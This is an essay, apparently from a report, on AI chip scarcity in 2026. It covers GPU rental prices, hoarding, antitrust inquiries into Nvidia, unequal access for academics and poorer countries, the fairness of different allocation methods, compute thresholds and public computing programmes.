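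Falling prices for AI services added to their problems. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, attributes the fall in token prices to cheaper open models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic. From late August to late November, B200 rents rose 48% while Anthropic's token prices fell 49%, according to Parekh's figures. A reseller matching that cut would need 2.9 times as many tokens from each B200 hour to keep the same margin. Better software can provide some of that increase, but probably not all of it in three months.

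In 2026, ordinary users could buy more AI for less money if they were willing to use someone else's service. Hardware scarcity mainly affected people who wanted to train a model or run one on hardware they controlled.

### Rents begin to fall

In late November SpaceX cut the rent it charged for small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to $10-12, about what its largest customers already paid. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s, and SpaceX offered them to new tenants from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the going rate. Ornn's index for the B300 had fallen 24% since mid-October, and its indexes for the H200 and B200 had fallen 16% and 9% since early November. SemiAnalysis found that contract prices for the B300 and the related GB300 fell 10% that month, the first monthly fall on record for most contract types.

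Sellers also had servers they couldn't rent out, according to The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*. SemiAnalysis didn't think demand had weakened. It pointed to Nvidia's programme with the neoclouds, SpaceX's plans for 3 gigawatts of capacity, and about 300 megawatts that had lost their tenants because of the new US rule on renting chips to Chinese companies. Buyers could now reserve as many as 20,000 GB300s for February 2027.

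The fall in prices was uneven. In the week to 28 November, prices rose again for the B200, H100 and H200 but fell for the B300. Musk said prices were falling for groups of up to about 5,000 GPUs and rising for some larger, tightly connected clusters, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says SpaceX's Average GPU Rental Price Rises* (2026). SpaceX's own price cut for small clusters is consistent with the first claim. The claim about larger clusters is harder to check, and Musk has a commercial interest in it because SpaceX rents them out.

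If Musk is right, the easing helps small laboratories much more than it helps anyone hoping to compete with the leaders. At the speed Meta achieved, 5,000 H100s could train the 70-billion-parameter example in about five weeks, but would need more than a year and a half to reach 10^26 FLOP. Blackwell chips would be a few times faster.

The bank JPMorgan expected chip shipments to rise from 16.3 million in 2026 to 23.3 million in 2027, Parekh notes. Getting the chips running may take longer, because new data centres face slow permits and shortages of equipment and workers, as Bryant (2026) describes in *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion*.

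### How much of the shortage was hoarding

Some developers had rented more computing power than they could use. According to brokers cited in The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*, AI start-ups were quietly trying to pass on spare servers. Earlier in the year, SemiAnalysis had found that GPUs available without a contract had sold out and that companies with capacity were refusing to give it up.

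Keeping spare chips was a sensible precaution for each company. A start-up that had rented H100s at $1.70 in October 2025 would have had to pay $2.35 to replace them five months later, if it could replace them at all. But each unused chip made the shortage worse for everyone else, as over-ordering had in 2023. Once companies expect plenty of chips the following year, they can put their spare capacity back on the market within weeks.

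Nobody has measured how much capacity developers held unused. Anthropic's 50,000 H200s would draw about 70 megawatts, less than a quarter of what the export rule released, and they may not have been spare. The company could have been moving to newer chips when a lease ended. Hoarding probably raised the peak, but the long contracts and the slow supply of memory would have caused a shortage even without it.

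A cloud company can check who rents its chips, but if that customer sublets them through a broker, the company may not know who is using them. Regulators would need identity checks to cover these subtenants too. A ban on subletting, however, would leave spare chips idle and make hoarding worse.

### Antitrust inquiries into Nvidia

Competition authorities have looked at whether Nvidia uses its control of scarce chips to favour loyal customers. The French competition authority searched Nvidia's offices in September 2023, and in a 2024 opinion on generative AI it expressed concern about the industry's dependence on CUDA and about Nvidia's investments in clouds such as CoreWeave. The US Justice Department was reportedly asking in 2024 whether Nvidia penalised customers who also bought from its rivals. The European Commission has also asked Nvidia about allocation.

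Nvidia responded to the American reports by saying that it wins on merit and that customers can choose whatever suits them best. In September 2024 it also said that the Justice Department had not sent it a subpoena. The subpoenas of late 2026 concern chip smuggling. Outsiders cannot easily test Huang's assurance that Nvidia allocates "fairly", because a supplier can reward loyalty without putting anything in writing. An authority with access to Nvidia's orders and e-mails could compare how long similar customers waited.

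Nvidia's deals may also remove potential competitors. In December 2025 it licensed technology from Groq, a start-up that designed chips for inference, and hired its founder and other senior staff, reportedly for about $20 billion. Nvidia said it had not acquired the company and that the licence was not exclusive, so Groq could license the technology to others. Even so, Groq is a weaker rival without its leading engineers. Unlike most AI chips, Groq's did not need high-bandwidth memory, so they might have given buyers a way to avoid one of the main shortages.

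A finding against Nvidia on allocation could lead to rules about how it treats customers, and would fairly soon affect who gets chips. A challenge to the Groq deal would have more effect on the number of suppliers in a few years. In December 2024, the European Commission approved Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, whose software helps companies share GPUs among many jobs, without conditions.

### Who owns the chips

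Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Everyone else, including SpaceX, the neoclouds, every Chinese company, governments and universities, owned the remaining 29%. The five companies had increased their share even as Nvidia was helping smaller clouds expand.

Ownership is only a rough measure of control, because a long lease gives the tenant most of the practical benefits. Microsoft doesn't own IREN's chips, but it can use them for five years. Anthropic's access to 220,000 GPUs at SpaceX, a competitor, is less secure, because either side can cancel on 90 days' notice once the initial period ends.

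## Whether control through hardware is fair

A few large companies have a dependable supply of chips because they own them or lease them long-term. Most other people who work on AI rely on whatever a university, a public programme or a small budget provides. Whether that is unfair, and whether deliberate control would be fairer, depends partly on who can't get enough chips now.

### What academic researchers have

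In spring 2024 the typical academic AI researcher could use four GPUs for days at a time. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions for *$100K or 100 Days*. Only 10% had access to H100s, and 85% had no budget for renting from a cloud. Two-thirds rated their institution's cluster 3 out of 5 or lower. Some waited two or three days for GPUs, and longer before deadlines.

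The sample is small, and the survey spread by word of mouth, Twitter and Slack, so it may have attracted people who were unhappy with their hardware. But a much larger study found the same number. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) searched 34,828 papers from eight AI conferences and found 5,889 on foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other work builds on. Among those that reported how many GPUs they used, the median was four. The mean was 46 because a few projects used far more.

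Only about one paper in six gave the number of GPUs used, so Hao and colleagues also surveyed 229 first authors. Where they could compare the two sources, 46% of authors had used more GPUs than their paper reported. Neither source covers projects that people abandoned or never started because they lacked hardware.

It's unclear how much having few GPUs harms a researcher's career. The number of GPUs correlated only modestly with citations, though total computing speed correlated more strongly. At one leading conference, accepted and rejected papers had used very similar amounts of hardware. Famous laboratories have both more chips and more readers, so the chips themselves may explain little of either correlation.

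Many company researchers are short of hardware too. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023) found that about 62% of 312 NLP researchers had fewer than eight GPUs, and found no evidence that industry had significantly more than academia. Yet *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) reports that industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024, and that Epoch AI found none from academia. These findings are compatible if a few companies have far more hardware than everyone else, including most other companies. In the 2023 survey, 88% of respondents together had less than a tenth of the GPUs.

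Four GPUs can do more than many academics assume. The developers of Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters, trained it on 64 GPUs in three days. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated from short test runs that four A100s could train it in 18 days with well-chosen settings, using less than half the GPU time. One respondent's liberal arts college had four RTX 3090 gaming cards, which would need 77 days. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the A100s would need 170 days and the gaming cards almost five years. Training the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example would take four H100s 125 years. An academic can therefore study how small models learn, but often can't check whether the findings hold for large ones.

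### Start-ups and independent developers

The evidence on start-ups is weaker. The deposits and guarantees that cloud providers required in 2026 were a barrier. Canada awarded 66 million Canadian dollars to 44 AI companies in the first round of a compute fund that the responsible minister called "oversubscribed", according to Refdesk.ca's *Ottawa Awards $66M to 44 AI Companies*. The average award of 1.5 million Canadian dollars would rent about 45 H100s for a year at the October 2026 price. But nearly any company would like cheaper computing, so the number of applicants doesn't show how many would have failed without help.

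Independent researchers publish little of this work, and hardware is only one possible reason. Hao and colleagues found that 239 of about 6,500 papers had a senior author from outside universities and companies, and some of those authors worked at hospitals.

### Which countries have accelerators

Most countries have no public cloud with AI chips. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins) lists the regions, or groups of linked data centres, that six large American and Chinese cloud companies offered in October 2023. Only 39 countries had a region, and 30 had one with the Nvidia chips most relevant to AI. The United States and China had 49 of the 101 regions with such chips. Eight of the nine regions with H100s were in the United States, and the other was in the Netherlands. Thirteen countries had nothing newer than the V100, a 2017 chip.

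Lehdonvirta and colleagues call countries with chips suited to training models the "Compute North", those with chips better suited to running them the "Compute South", and the rest "Compute Deserts". Their census counts cloud regions rather than chips, and it leaves out private clusters and Google's own processors. For example, Switzerland's only GPU region offered V100s, although a Swiss programme was about to give the country's universities 10,000 H100s, according to Khandelwal and colleagues.

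A later Oxford census added three European providers and found accelerators in 132 regions across 33 countries, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Brazil was the only South American country on the list and South Africa the only African one. The first census had also found V100s in Argentina, Chile and Peru. Either the providers had withdrawn them or the researchers had changed what they counted, so the two totals don't give a reliable trend.

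People in a country without accelerators can still rent them abroad. African companies and researchers have long relied on cloud services in Europe and the United States, according to *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026). An hour on an H100 may cost a team in Nairobi the same as one in Boston, but it takes a much larger share of a typical Kenyan research budget. Governments also can't easily inspect or regulate a data centre in another country.

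### What a fair allocation would be

An equal split isn't obviously fair, because some AI work needs many chips at once. The Digital Research Alliance of Canada (2025), which runs the country's shared academic computers, received 702 applications for 2025. It had 19,475 units of GPU capacity, equivalent to about 1,600 H100s at 12.2 units each. A single team using all of them could train the 70-billion-parameter example in under four months. An equal split would give each project about two H100s, enough for a lot of useful research, but the same training run would take about two centuries.

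Fairness also depends on how people get chips and what they can do if they lose. The table compares five methods.

| Method | Who wins | What losers can do | Does it track safety? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | Whoever can pay most | Bid more | No |
| Queue | People who can wait or who heard first | Complain if the seller changes the rules | No |
| Lottery | Anyone, but more often people with several entries | Enter again | No |
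| Need or merit | Applicants whom reviewers rate highly | Revise the proposal and reapply | Only if reviewers consider it |
| Licence | Applicants who meet legal conditions | Appeal, if the law allows it | It can, if the conditions target risk |

Reviewers and licensing officials can consider safety, but they don't always do so. Canada's reviewers score scientific quality, feasibility and efficient use, but not the risk of misuse. American export licensing depends largely on the buyer's country. An exporter can appeal a refusal within the Commerce Department, but the foreign customer can't.

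Merit review also tends to favour people who already have good facilities. Canada considers an applicant's previous GPU use. On America's shared research computers, the leading research universities (R1) accounted for about 71% of users and three-quarters of computing time from 2014 to 2023, according to Allen and Taufer. A lottery would give newcomers a better chance, though some winners wouldn't be ready to use the chips. Limiting the lottery to proposals that pass a basic technical review would avoid most of that waste.

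### The case for limiting the largest users

If only a few very large models are dangerous, limits can protect many people while burdening very few. At the speed Meta achieved, a researcher with four H100s would take almost 200 years to reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP and 2,000 years to reach California's. Sastry and colleagues propose five safeguards, including the exclusion of small-scale computing, as the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence notes. In a shortage, by contrast, the people with the least money lose access first.

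People who never use the chips also have a claim to fair treatment. If a model helps someone cause an epidemic, the victims will include people who had no say in its training and gained nothing from it. Fairness requires weighing a company's freedom to train whatever it can afford against these people's interest in avoiding that risk.

This argument works only while dangerous abilities require enormous computing power. As the requirement falls, legislators would have to either lower the threshold until it affected university groups or accept that it no longer covered the danger.

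### Objections and replies

Compute-based rules can protect the companies that already lead. Suppose compliance costs $5 million a year. That is about 4% of the $140 million needed to rent the chips for a 10^26 FLOP run, but negligible for Anthropic, which spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in one quarter. Supporters can reply that anyone able to pay for such a run can afford to comply, and that California applies some of its duties only to companies with revenue above $500 million. This is a good answer for reporting rules but a weaker one for licences, because established companies can lobby over the conditions and a six-month delay could ruin a start-up.

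Gomes argues that open-weight models are one of the main ways for poorer countries to have AI of their own, because most of these countries can't train leading models. Restricting open-weight models would therefore make them more dependent on foreign services. It would also push users toward unsupervised channels. Part of the evidence for this last claim is a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69% of organisations suspected or knew that staff were using forbidden AI tools. But employees breaking workplace rules are weak evidence of what happens when a country can't get chips.

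A training threshold doesn't have to stop people from downloading a finished model, and using one keeps getting cheaper. Gomes answers that cheap access to a foreign company's service doesn't let a country build models for its own languages and laws. This is a serious objection to relying on hosted services, but a weaker one to relying on open weights, which people can adapt with little hardware. Country quotas, such as those in the abandoned diffusion rule, are harder to defend because they limit careful and reckless buyers alike.

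Scarce hardware also weakens outside scrutiny of AI. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of CLIP, a model that links images and text. People credited much of its success to its training method, and about three years passed before controlled experiments showed that the method deserved less credit. If more groups had been able to repeat the training, they might have found this sooner. Even examining a finished model can take more hardware than most academics have. The weights of the 748-billion-parameter DeepSeek model mentioned earlier would fill seven H100s.

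Compute thresholds would exempt nearly all work by outside researchers, and reporting rules would give these researchers more information. For closed models, the main obstacle is getting the company's permission, not a lack of chips. Shortages therefore probably do more harm to outside scrutiny at present than compute regulation does. Restricting the release of open weights, however, would hinder that scrutiny by taking away the models outsiders can examine most freely.

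The most serious objection is that badly designed controls could centralise power, as Sastry and colleagues themselves warn. A government that decides who may train a large model could favour its friends or punish its critics, and foreigners who depend on its decision can't vote it out. But leaving chips to the market also gives a few organisations power over everyone else. When Nvidia or a cloud company turns a customer down, it doesn't have to publish its criteria, give reasons or hear an appeal. A licensing system that did all three would be fairer, even though a government can enforce its decisions more harshly. A secret or purely discretionary licensing system would probably be worse than the market.

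### How large the public alternatives are

Governments can also provide computing power to people who lack it. GovAI's *Computing Power and the Governance of AI* lists three goals: monitoring AI development, directing resources toward more desirable purposes, and enforcing rules. The main American effort to widen access is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a pilot that began in January 2024 and gives researchers and teachers access to government-funded and donated computing.

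CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, estimated that the pilot's first six systems were equivalent to about 5,000 H100s. But 87.5% of that came from Summit, an old supercomputer due to close in October 2024. Even with every chip running at full speed, the time set aside for AI projects would provide 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than DeepSeek used to train V3.

The pilot has since added newer machines. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists federally supported systems that include 1,360 chips of the H100's generation. Older GPUs bring the total to the equivalent of about 1,800 H100s, which is less than half the computing speed of the original six systems. Nvidia, Amazon and Google had paused their cloud contributions, but Microsoft and others were still taking part.

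The table compares several public programmes with the 220,000 GPUs that Anthropic rents from SpaceX.

| Programme | Approximate size | Share of Anthropic's SpaceX GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's academic systems (2025) | 1,600 H100 equivalents | 0.7% |
| NAIRR's federally supported systems (January 2026) | 1,800 H100 equivalents | 0.8% |
| Isambard-AI, Britain (2025) | 5,400 GPUs | 2.5% |
| Swiss universities' programme | 10,000 GPUs | 5% |
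| JUPITER, a European supercomputer in Germany (2025) | 24,000 GPUs | 11% |
| India's subsidised GPUs (2025) | 38,000 GPUs of various kinds | 17% |

The comparison understates Anthropic's advantage, because the company also has other suppliers and each public programme divides its chips among many users. In India's programme, unlike the others, private companies own the GPUs and the government subsidises the rent, which brought the average price down to about 65 rupees (roughly 75 US cents) an hour.

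To get time on NAIRR, researchers submit a proposal of up to three pages and wait as long as three months, plus one to three weeks for setup. Those who first want to test a system can get a smaller allocation after a two-week review. By 2025 the pilot had received more than 600 requests and approved 350 projects, according to the NAIRR Pilot. If those projects had shared the systems of January 2026 equally, each would have had about five H100s. Applicants can also ask to keep their proposals hidden from the pilot's private partners, which helps protect researchers whose work might embarrass one of them.

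Germany has 87 academic clusters, according to *An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* (2026). Ten serve only particular research groups, twelve require a peer-reviewed proposal from most outsiders, and nine require only a simple request.

Canada publishes the clearest figures on unmet demand. In 2025 the Digital Research Alliance of Canada awarded 31% of the GPU capacity that applicants requested, up from 21% the year before, and 84% of the CPU capacity. The GPU requests totaled about 3,600 H100s, less than a quarter of the cluster Meta used for Llama 3. Renting the 2,500 that were requested but not awarded for a year at the October 2026 price would cost about $59 million, roughly what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure every 13 hours in summer 2026.

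That calculation probably makes the gap look easier to close than it is. The Alliance says most applicants request more GPU time than they use, but researchers also base their plans on how much they expect to get. When Canada's capacity tripled in 2025, requests nearly doubled.

The United States is now making NAIRR permanent. Bruch (2026) reports that the National Science Foundation is giving the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run an operations centre. Spending all of that money on renting H100s would pay for fewer than 300 at a time. The centre can make access easier, but a much larger resource would need separate funding for chips.

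### Sharing control as well as chips

Users of a public computer often have little say over its rules. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) proposes that communities manage AI resources together, using principles that the political economist Elinor Ostrom drew from long-lasting fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. Under these principles, a shared cluster would have clear rules on who may use it and what they must contribute, and users could change those rules. Monitors would answer to the users, penalties would start small, and users could settle disputes quickly and cheaply.

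A cluster is in one way easier to manage than a fishery, because its operator can cut off a cheat immediately. Canada's system already has some of these features, including more than 100 academic volunteers who judge applications. The BigScience collaboration also built a large model, BLOOM, collectively, but trained it on a public supercomputer provided by the French state. A community without such a sponsor would have to raise the money itself.

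Countries could pool chips in a similar way. *Programmable Sovereignty* suggests that those outside the United States and China share enough computing power to make their dependence on the two "reversible", without trying to build every part of the technology themselves. Buying a "sovereign AI" package from Nvidia, Microsoft or another American company often changes the form of a country's dependence without removing it, according to Stanford HAI, a research institute. A shared pool would still need imported chips, probably from Nvidia, but no single government could decide who used them. Members would need to agree beforehand on whose work comes first when capacity runs short.
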